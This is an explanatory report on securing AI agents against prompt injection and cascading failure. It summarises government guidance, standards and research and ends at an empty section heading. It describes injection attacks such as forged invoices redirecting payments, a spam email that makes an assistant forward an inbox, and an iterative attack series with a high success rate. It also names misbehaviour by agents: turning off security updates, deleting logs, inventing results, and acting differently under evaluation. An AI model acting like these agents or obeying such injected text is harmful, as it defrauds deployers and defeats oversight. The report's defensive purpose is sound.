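# Cybersecurity for AI agents and the risk of cascading failure in connected digital infrastructure

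## AI agents, their weak points and how failures spread

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, use tools, observe the results and continue with little human input. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can also send an email, change a database record or pay a bill. Companies use agents to write software, process documents, answer customers and keep computer systems running. Because an agent works through real accounts on real networks, it does damage directly when it malfunctions or an outsider takes control of it. The damage can then spread to any person or program that relies on the agent's work.

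Computer security deals with what keeps a single agent secure. In research on cascading failure, engineers, economists and network scientists study how trouble in one part of a power grid, a banking system or a computer network brings down other parts, and what determines whether a failure stays local.

### The parts of an agent and its loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model by itself can only take in text and produce text. The harness is the surrounding program that turns the model's text into actions and turns the outcomes back into text for the model. The scaffold adds tools, such as web search or access to a database, and memory, which carries notes from one step to later ones. Most tools also require credentials, which are keys,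 passwords or tokens that prove to another system that the agent may use it. How much harm an agent can do depends far more on its credentials than on the model, which largely determines how clever the agent is.

The developer builds the agent, and the deployer (called the "operator" in some official guidance) runs it in an organisation. They are often different companies, and the deployer usually decides which accounts the agent can use.

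Suppose a furniture maker deploys an agent to handle supplier invoices, and a timber merchant emails a bill for £4,200. The agent plans its first step, which is to find the matching purchase order. It acts by querying the order database, and observes the result, an order for £4,200 of oak. It plans again, looks up the delivery record, observes that the oak arrived on Tuesday, and approves the payment. If the delivery record had been missing, the same loop might have led the agent to write to the warehouse and wait for a reply, without anyone having programmed that step. This ability to choose their own steps makes agents useful, but it also means a deployer cannot list in advance everything an agent will do.

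### How an outsider takes control

The invoice agent has to read mail from strangers, so an attacker can send it an invoice containing text that a human reader would overlook, telling the agent to replace the timber merchant's bank details with the attacker's own. This is called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make it do what the attacker wants. If the attack works, the agent pays the attacker using its own valid credentials, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server.

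The weakness comes from how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database can keep the command separate from the visitor's text. A language model receives the deployer's instructions, the email and its attachment as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no such separation, and predicts what comes next. Developers can filter out suspicious text, train models to prioritize the deployer's instructions, or mark which passages are only data. Each of these lowers the odds of a successful attack, but David C thinks it quite likely that no complete fix will ever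 exist. This argument is based on the design of current models and is not a proof.

Researchers measure how vulnerable an agent is by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Even a low rate can be dangerous if an attacker tries repeatedly. If 3% of malicious invoices succeed and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends fifty has a 78% chance that at least one gets through. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure and a defender who notices the failures can block the sender.

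The invoice agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program with wide access that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company selling computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the bills.

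Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to keep them apart. The code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. His remedy was to tie each permission to a particular use, so that the compiler could never apply the company's authority to a file name supplied by the user. The invoice agent also acts on authority from the finance department while reading text from anyone who writes to it. Hardy's programmers could say exactly which authority each line of the compiler needed, but a language model has no lines of code that can be matched to an authority in this way. This is why David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do.

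### Limiting the damage

The oldest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the underlying idea with an airline. A reservations clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but only gate staff can print the full passenger list. For the furniture maker, least privilege means that an agent checking invoices can read purchase orders but cannot edit bank details. David C passes on a stricter rule of thumb, that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Applied literally, this rule would stop the agent from approving anything while it reads supplier mail, so the company would have to split the job in two or bring back a human clerk. Such restrictions are inconvenient,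 so deployers are tempted to skip them.

Least privilege reduces the blast radius, which is everything that one compromised or faulty component can damage. MIT's *Privilege Separation* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that software will contain bugs and attackers will exploit some of them, so designers should plan for a break-in and limit the harm that each component can cause. Segmentation also shrinks the blast radius, by dividing a system so that trouble in one part cannot reach the others.

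*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a similar hypothetical case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The size of the loss depends on the agent's permissions much more than on the importance of the compromised tool.

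These failures can all happen without an attacker. The same agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they force restarts. Least privilege helps here too, because an agent without permission to change the update settings cannot make this mistake.

### Three routes to a wide failure

Other agents might rely on the invoice agent's output. At the furniture maker, a forecasting agent could use the approvals to predict how much cash the company will have, and a purchasing agent could use that forecast to order more timber. At the merchant, a third agent could release the next delivery as soon as an approval arrives. Such arrangements were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that, outside software development, companies rarely connected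 agents on purpose. The researchers expect more connections as agents take on more functions.

Once these links exist, one bad approval can start a cascade, in which one failure causes others. Widespread failures can happen in three ways, not all of which are cascades.

Contagion is the spread of a failure from one component to another through a link between them. For example, a false approval distorts a forecast and the forecast prompts a wrong order, though each agent has done its own job correctly on bad information. The link may carry an error or a further injected instruction addressed to the next agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which errors accumulated without an attack. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and the share of factual questions that could be answered correctly from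 the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version. GPT-3.5 is an old model and changes of style make omissions more likely, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. The experiment does show that information can decay along a chain without any single step looking like a breakdown.

In a common-cause failure, many components fail together because they share a part, supplier, model or update. For example, if a thousand companies run invoice agents on the same model and an update makes it misread decimal commas, all thousand could start approving wrong amounts on the same morning, even if the agents aren't connected to each other. An attacker's text that deceives one of these agents may well deceive the rest. Hammond and colleagues think agents are likely to share models because few companies can afford to build leading ones. Buying from several suppliers gives only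 limited protection. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Load redistribution is the shift of work from failed components to surviving ones, which may then be overloaded. Suppose ten invoice-processing services share a market equally, each running at 85% of its capacity. If one fails and its customers spread evenly over the other nine, those nine run at 94%. If another fails, the remaining eight would need to run at 106%, which is more than they can handle. Had the ten started at 70%, the market would have reached its limit only after losing three services. Failures can spread this way even if the services pass no false data to each other and share no code.

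These routes call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Cutting the links between agents stops contagion but does not fix a faulty update that every agent has already installed. Shutting down a suspect service protects the agents that rely on it but shifts its work to the remaining services, which can overload them. Actual failures may also combine routes. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small flaw makes a group of agents pass tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. This overload then leads to contagion, as some agents invent results and others accept them as true.

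Speed matters on every route. Links are tightly coupled when they have so little slack or delay that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. The coupling is tight if the merchant's agent ships timber within seconds of an approval, and loose if approvals wait overnight for a clerk's review, which gives the furniture maker some hours to catch a forgery. Replacing clerks with agents tends to remove such pauses, usually on purpose. One substitute is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a limit is crossed, for example by stopping all payments once more than five suppliers have changed their bank details in an hour. A circuit breaker also stops honest payments, so setting the limit involves a trade-off. Control over the agents is also divided, since the furniture maker's management can halt all of its own agents but not the merchant's.

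Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system disables the whole system. If a furniture maker loses £4,200 to a forged invoice, the loss is contained. If a fault in a shared model stops payments at thousands of companies, and their suppliers then cannot pay wages, the payment system is failing. Testing agents one at a time will not reveal this risk, because each agent may work as intended by itself even when the network does not.

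### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about agent security and cascading failure rest on several kinds of evidence, each with different strengths and limits. Expert guidance collects the measures practitioners think prudent. It can appear before anyone has good data, but it seldom includes estimates of how much a given measure reduces the risk. Theory shows what follows from certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in a real network. Experiments can isolate a cause, by changing one defence and counting how many attacks still succeed. They cover only the attacks that somebody tried, and more testing cannot fully remove that limit. As Saltzer and Schroeder explained, security means preventing every unauthorised use, so proving it would require anticipating every threat. Incident records show what has happened, including combinations that nobody had thought to test.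 Bondank and Chester (2020) describe a blackout that affected around 50 million people and arose from hot weather, high demand, badly managed vegetation, too little spare equipment and poor communication. It surprised the grid's managers, and the causes became clear only when a task force studied the event afterwards. Such records over-represent failures that somebody noticed and reported, and they rarely count the occasions when the same conditions did no harm. Statistics can supply frequencies and typical sizes where there are many comparable events, which is truer of power cuts than of agent failures, but even long records contain few of the very largest disasters. Stress tests put a system or an organisation through a severe scenario that has not yet occurred. They can expose a missing backup or a plan that does not work, but only within the scenarios their designers chose. Expert forecasts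 reach further ahead but rest on judgement.

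## The baseline measures that governments and standards bodies recommend

The fullest official list of security measures for agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance that contains the procurement case. CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, announced its release on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from five countries took part, including both CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to secure agents through their existing IT security programme rather than treat agent security as a separate discipline. They also advise companies never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and they assign each group of measures to developers, vendors or deployers.

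### Five groups of risk

Privilege risks come from what an agent has permission to do. The procurement agent is one example. Another is a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. Stolen credentials are also a privilege risk, because a thief with an agent's key can do anything the agent is permitted to do.

Design and configuration risks are weaknesses built into a system before the agent starts work. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company connects a customer-support agent to an outside scheduling component without reviewing what the component can do. The system checks permissions once, at start-up, and stores the result. An attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. No barrier separates the support agent from the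 agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.

Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its developer did not intend. The agencies imagine an update agent that can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so, although the insider does not. The agencies also warn that some models behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, which makes test results harder to trust.

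Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world. For example, agents can pass tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. An attacker can also publish a lookalike tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and they more often pick tools with persuasively worded descriptions.

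Accountability risks concern what happens after a failure. If a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent all contribute to a wrong payment, and each keeps its own partial log, the company may never find out which one made the mistake.

These groups overlap. The agencies classify the procurement case under privilege, but it also involves a poor configuration and logs that mislead investigators. Most of the measures below therefore address more than one group.

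### Identity, access and separation

The first measure is to give every agent its own cryptographic identity. To prove which agent it is, the agent's software signs a message with a secret key, and the receiving system checks the signature against a matching public certificate. This makes it hard for one agent to pose as another and lets investigators separate an agent's actions from those of the employee it works for. The developer has to build agents that can hold their own keys. The deployer keeps a register of approved agents, periodically compares it with the agents running, and refuses any key not on it.

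Common practice is often worse. *Back to the Future*, an article by Fisher and Galluzzo from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people who give an agent their own login, which leaves no reliable way to tell the two apart. Developers also like API keys, which are strings of characters that give access to a service without proving who is using them, so a stolen key works for a thief. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes securing nine agents at a healthcare technology company and finding 12 such keys in a single agent's configuration file. The NIST article favours short-lived credentials with a narrow purpose, and points to a technique that ties a credential to a secret key so that a stolen copy is useless without that key. These measures don't prevent prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still signs with its own genuine key.

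Least privilege becomes much stricter when a system enforces it at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sending each of the agent's requests through a central policy service, which decides whether to allow it as the agent makes it. Just before a sensitive action, the agent receives a credential that expires when the job is done. This would have stopped the attack on the support agent, because the attacker would have had no stored permission to exploit. The deployer writes the permissions and runs the policy service, and the developer must ensure that no tool call can bypass it.

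The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Following this rule would also have stopped the insider, because the policy service would have checked the insider's rights along with the update agent's and blocked the deletion of the logs.

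Deciding what counts as least privilege can be hard. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose two open questions. The first is how a company can set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The second is what should happen when an agent combines several pieces of data and the result is more sensitive than any of the parts.

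Isolation limits the damage when an agent's permissions are wrong. Maiti describes three barriers. A sandbox intercepts every request the agent makes to the operating system, so a malicious command cannot reach other agents' files or the underlying machine. A separate small program holds the credentials and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never has a key it could leak. Network rules let each type of agent contact only a short list of addresses. The sandbox made reading files 20 to 40% slower and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to answer. These delays matter little for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

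The deployer sets up most of this containment, although the developer can ship the agent with it already in place. These barriers don't prevent every leak, because an agent allowed to post to the company's messaging service can still post something confidential there, regardless of the network rules for other addresses. Isolation also makes agents less useful. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, by default confines each agent that comes with a supplier's software to that supplier's own product, and so gives up some automation across products.

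Approved tool lists and component inventories cover the parts an agent is built from. The deployer allows only listed tools, in versions that someone has checked. The developer supplies a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside the product. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, also requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they release. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An approved list keeps out lookalike tools. It does less against an approved tool that an attacker later compromises, but the deployer can then use the inventory to find which agents use that tool.

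### Checks on inputs, outputs and costly actions

Input checks screen text for malicious instructions before it reaches the model, and output checks test what the agent produces before anything acts on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend filtering for prompt injection, checking what tools return, and confirming critical facts with more than one source. They say input checks only partially mitigate the common risks. Developers build most of these checks, while deployers know which facts matter in their business and where to confirm them.

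Some checks are stronger because they do not depend on recognising an attack. IMDA advises developers to make tools accept only strictly formatted input and to have agents exchange structured fields instead of free text. If a purchasing agent can receive only a supplier number, an amount and a date, an attacker has no obvious place to put instructions. Where free text is unavoidable, a second model can review it. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in the same collection of cases, built a system that answers security questionnaires, cutting a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. One model checks whether each answer matches the evidence, and the system stops trying if an answer still fails after three rounds. A reviewing model can also be wrong, especially if it misses the same kinds of errors as the first model.

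Human approval is for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, such as deleting records, sending money or resetting a system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that the designers or the deployer, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want a human to approve as well when the stakes are high. The developer has to make the agent pause for approval, and the deployer has to find someone competent to give or refuse it.

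The weak point of human approval is the approver's attention. In the NIST article, Fisher and Galluzzo compare the problem with an attack on login systems in which criminals send repeated approval requests until the tired victim accepts one. An agent that asks too often trains people to click "allow" in the same way, even when there is no attacker. IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change a proposal and how long they take to decide. Someone who approves everything within seconds is probably not reviewing the proposals.

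Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, limits how often it asks for approval. By default it reads files without asking, but it needs permission to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, but a suspicious variation on an approved command triggers a new request. The agent explains complicated commands in ordinary language, including their side effects. This seems a sensible compromise, though IMDA gives no figures on whether it helps engineers catch more bad commands.

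### Logs, monitoring and recovery

A log is useful evidence only if the agent cannot rewrite it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in enclaves that have no write access to the logs, so another component must do the recording. They also recommend holding any request to delete a log until a human has reviewed it. The developer makes the agent's actions recordable, and the deployer stores the records where the agent cannot alter them. Logs do not prevent incidents directly, but they shorten investigations and deter insiders who would otherwise ask an agent to erase evidence of their actions.

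It is less obvious what to record. Long chains of reasoning produce enormous, repetitive logs in which important lines are easy to miss. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached a decision. Records of tool calls are therefore better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own explanation.

Monitoring means reading those records while there is still time to act. Deployers set rules or learn what normal activity looks like, and software raises an alert when the agent departs from either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitors and comparing the agent's stated actions with its actual ones. They also suggest rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions after unexpected events, which act as a small circuit breaker. Monitoring works best against abrupt changes, so an attacker who stays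 within the agent's usual pattern may go unnoticed for a long time.

In a staged deployment, an agent starts with little access and gains more as evidence accumulates. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The deployer decides when to widen access, but the evidence behind that decision can become outdated. ETSI therefore advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests.

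Rollback returns a system to an earlier, known good state. The developer keeps old versions of the agent, and the deployer keeps copies of the data the agent can change. Rollback can restore a database but cannot recall an email or retrieve a payment that has left the bank, so irreversible actions need approval beforehand.

An incident response plan sets out what staff should do when the other measures fail, including who can switch the agent off, how to revoke its keys and whom to warn. ETSI requires both developers and deployers to write, test and maintain such a plan. Deployers must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed specifically at AI. Each company's incident response plan should also list the other agents that rely on the one being shut down.

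### The measures applied to the procurement case

The attack in the procurement case starts with a minor tool, exploits the agent's privileges, and ends in altered contracts and false payments. Other agents have also come to trust the procurement agent's output. The table shows where each measure could break this chain.

| Measure | Where it would break the chain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
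| Separate identity | The tool has its own key, so its direct requests do not carry the agent's name | Requests that the tool tricks the agent into making |
| Least privilege at every call | The policy service refuses changes unrelated to the current purchase | Fraud within the agent's ordinary limits |
| Isolation | The tool cannot reach the finance system, email or contracts by itself | False information that the tool returns to the agent |
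| Approved tools and inventories | A review rejects the tool, or limits it, before anyone connects it | A sound tool that an attacker compromises later |
| Input and output checks | A filter catches instructions in the tool's reply, or a second check finds that a payment does not match the signed contract | Wording that the filter misses, and errors in both records |
| Human approval | A manager sees the changed contract or the payment before it takes effect | A manager who approves without reading |
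| Logs the agent cannot alter | Investigators can trace each action back to the tool, if the log records tool calls | The loss itself |
| Monitoring | A burst of contract changes raises an alert and suspends the agent | Small, slow frauds that look like normal business |
| Staged deployment | The agent can only draft approvals during its first months | The same attack once the company widens its access |
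| Rollback | The company restores the original contracts | Money already paid |
| Incident response | Staff revoke the agent's keys and warn the owners of agents that trusted it | Everything that happened before they noticed |

Least privilege and isolation act early and do not require anyone to recognise the attack. Identity controls do little by themselves here because the attacker works through a trusted agent. A company that authenticates its agents well but grants permissions carelessly is still exposed to theft. The last three measures in the table mainly determine how large the loss becomes.

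### Where the guidance agrees and differs

Other standards bodies recommend much the same measures. The standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers AI systems of all kinds and sets out 13 principles, from design to disposal. Like the six agencies, it requires limited permissions, an inventory of components, testing, logs and recovery plans. It goes further on training data, because an attacker who corrupts the data can corrupt the model, and on the secure deletion of old models. It does not require each agent to have its own identity, so a developer could meet every requirement and still let ten agents share one account.

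NIST has concentrated on that omission. Maiti reports that it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with identity, authorisation and security as priorities but no implementation guidance for healthcare. In the same month, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The candidates include OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The proposal covers agents inside a company but not agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not cover the timber merchant's agent in the earlier invoice example.

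Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, told a conference in November that the draft had attracted more than 600 formal responses. Progress since then has been slow. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, still described the work as a potential project in mid-November 2026 on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page has replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.) The centre has published a summary of the comments and takes further feedback on a rolling basis. NIST is still asking what a good cryptographic identity for an agent would contain, although the six agencies already tell companies to give every agent one.

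OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, bases its guidance on how agents can be attacked. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks includes hijacked goals, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of human trust. OWASP also proposes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. Least privilege, by contrast, limits only access, so it treats two agents with the same access to a payment system the same way, even if one follows a fixed procedure and the other decides for itself when to pay. Applying least agency would also mean asking whether the second agent needs that autonomy.

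Singapore's IMDA makes a similar distinction between the actions an agent can take and its freedom to choose among them. It clearly prefers to restrict both with software that makes an action impossible before relying on a prompt that forbids it. The six agencies also recommend hard constraints, but list them alongside prompt instructions and trained behaviour without ranking them as plainly. IMDA's preference seems right for any action that a fixed rule can describe, because a model can misread an instruction but cannot call a tool it has no access to. Designs with formal guarantees take this idea further. For harms that are hard to define in advance, such as offensive content, IMDA accepts that a model may be better at identifying them.

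The largest disagreement is over where agents should be used. The six agencies would restrict them to low-risk work, whereas IMDA asks companies to weigh the risk of each use, add controls and decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk.

### Which duties are binding

All of these documents are advisory unless a law or contract makes them binding. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company that ignored the framework might struggle to justify that decision after an accident.

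The European standard is voluntary. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a company has to meet every applicable "shall" only if it wants to claim conformity. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's catalogue lists no related directives or regulations for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which suggests that following the standard does not by itself establish compliance with any EU law. Buyers can still make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

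Two EU laws impose security duties. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead the model. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that books meeting rooms would not. Deployers of high-risk systems also have duties, including human oversight and keeping logs. ETSI warns that a deployer that changes a system can become its provider under the Act, so the division of duties is not fixed.

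The Act's security duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the 2024 text, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026 for most uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The latest amended text will show which dates apply.

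The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027 and include secure design, security updates and a software bill of materials. These duties fall on the developer that sells an agent as a product. A company that only runs the agent is not the manufacturer, so the Act does not require it to limit the agent's permissions or review the payments the agent makes.

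### Low-risk tasks only

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Companies already use them for much more than that. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners themselves note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence.

Several of IMDA's cases would fail the agencies' test. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. X0PA sells agents that help shortlist job candidates. Bank of Singapore uses agents to read tax filings and company reports and draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. Maiti's nine agents, which are not among IMDA's cases, work for a company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks.

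Bank of Singapore and Terminal 3 reduce the danger in different ways. The bank's agents see sensitive documents but make no decisions, and staff validate each memo. Terminal 3's agent helps to pay people but sees only reference codes, while salaries and bank details stay inside a protected area of the hardware. Before each payroll run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Although payroll is a high-stakes task, this agent can do less harm than a "low-risk" email assistant with access to every inbox.

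This suggests that the agencies' rule is wrong to sort tasks by name. A task's name indicates what could go wrong if the agent had no restrictions, but the actual danger also depends on what the agent can see, what it can change and whether anyone can reverse those changes. Dayos's three questions about IT requests come closer to covering these factors. The agencies' own measures also support this view, since there would be little need for combined human and multi-agent approval of high-stakes actions if agents never took part in them.

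The introduction to the guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks, but the conclusion recommends starting with such tasks and expanding step by step. The gradual approach is easier to defend, though the strict limit still has some merit for a company with no security staff. Such a company is unlikely to build anything like Terminal 3's hardware controls and may not notice when its agents' permissions are too wide.

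The cases show that some companies use agents for sensitive work, but not how common or safe this is. Companies supplied the cases for a government publication and had little reason to volunteer their failures. IMDA does not report how any of these controls held up against a determined attacker.

### How much each measure helps

None of this guidance gives a figure for how much a measure reduces harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them by effect. A furniture maker that could afford only two of them could not tell from the list whether isolation and human approval would prevent more losses than monitoring and better filters.

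The agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the five documents draw on each other and on the same few sources. The six agencies direct readers to OWASP, NIST and ETSI. ETSI cites OWASP, NIST, the British cybersecurity centre and the Australian Signals Directorate, and IMDA also cites OWASP. Still, there is a good argument for each measure, and some of the shared advice has a long record in ordinary computer security.

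The agencies say the figures are missing because current tests of agent security are so sensitive to small changes in wording, and so unlike real working conditions, that reliable validation is nearly impossible. Maiti gives one of the few accounts of a real deployment over time, in which an automated audit found four serious weaknesses over 90 days and the company fixed them. Maiti also matches the defences to eleven kinds of failure that other researchers had provoked in similar agents. This is useful engineering evidence, but it counts weaknesses fixed rather than attacks stopped, and there was no comparison group of unprotected agents. The assessment is also not independent, since Maiti was an executive responsible for trust at a healthcare technology company and also ran a technology firm.

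Even with good measurements of individual security measures, their combined effect would be hard to estimate because the measures affect each other. Tighter permissions make an agent ask for approval more often, and a tired approver is more likely to accept a request that should be refused. But isolation may make approval work better by leaving fewer dangerous actions to review. Testing human approval on its own could miss both effects.

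## What system design can guarantee against hijacked agents

Some researchers design agents so that certain harmful actions are impossible, rather than just less likely, even when the model follows an injected instruction. The software around the model has to provide this guarantee, because nobody knows how to build it into the model itself.

Marking a stranger's email as data does not fully separate it from the deployer's instructions. The markers are more tokens in the single sequence that David C described, and the model has only learned from examples to treat marked text differently. Nothing in the computation stops the marked text from affecting the output, and the agent could not summarise the email if something did. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, knew of no reliable remedy, and Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026),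 in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, still find that current models do not reliably keep instructions and data apart.

### An argument that no rule can always judge correctly

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data would not be enough to stop these attacks. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent should act on the email only if that statement is true, but an agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

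Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient's test result may go to a specialist with the patient's consent, but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five features to an agent's actions. An attacker can make a forbidden action look legitimate by falsifying any of them, for example by claiming consent that nobody gave.

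The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, a timber merchant has changed banks and emails the new details to a furniture maker. In the other, a forger sends the same email from the merchant's hacked account. Let *p* be the probability that the agent updates the bank details after reading the email. Because the agent has the same information in both situations, *p* is the same. The agent therefore helps the forger with probability *p* and turns away the honest merchant with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A fixed rule, which either always accepts this email or always rejects it, is wrong in one of the two situations. A more capable model would do no better, because it would still lack the information needed to tell them apart.

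The proof is sound, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only where two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that further verification can tell them apart. For example, the furniture maker could phone the merchant on a number it already had. They predict, but do not prove, that indistinguishable situations will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

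The proof also allows a defender to set *p* to zero. If a company decides that no email can ever change a supplier's bank details, then no forged email can change them, however convincing. The drawback is that honest suppliers have to wait for a phone call. So although the argument rules out a perfect judge of meaning, a defender can still set firm limits on what a hijacked agent can do.

Their main experiment illustrates the difference. The user of an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had asked for help that did not include sending anything. A second model wrote attack emails and revised them after each failure, in three series of up to 15 attempts per scenario. The assistant eventually sent an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised attacks. This is strong evidence that the model was bad at judging who had authorised what. But ordinary software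 could have stopped all of these attacks by disabling the sending tool whenever the user had asked only for a summary.

### Taking away one of three powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest such limit. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, such as human approval. A new session must start with an empty context so that text from the old one cannot carry over.

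In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an assistant to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The deployer can block this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or requiring approval before it writes to anyone new. The invoice agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' mail, sees financial records and makes payments. Under this rule, a person would have to approve its payments.

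The rule guarantees only that an injection cannot complete this particular chain, and only if the deployer has classified the inputs and tools correctly. A trusted sender's account can be hacked, and Meta warns that users may approve a request blindly. Meta also concedes that some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, fit the rule badly, and it gives no figures for how many tasks the rule blocks. Connecting agents can easily defeat the rule by accident. If one agent reads strangers' mail and passes a summary to another that can see the accounts and make payments, the pair has all three properties even though each agent has only two.

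### Six patterns for separating text from actions

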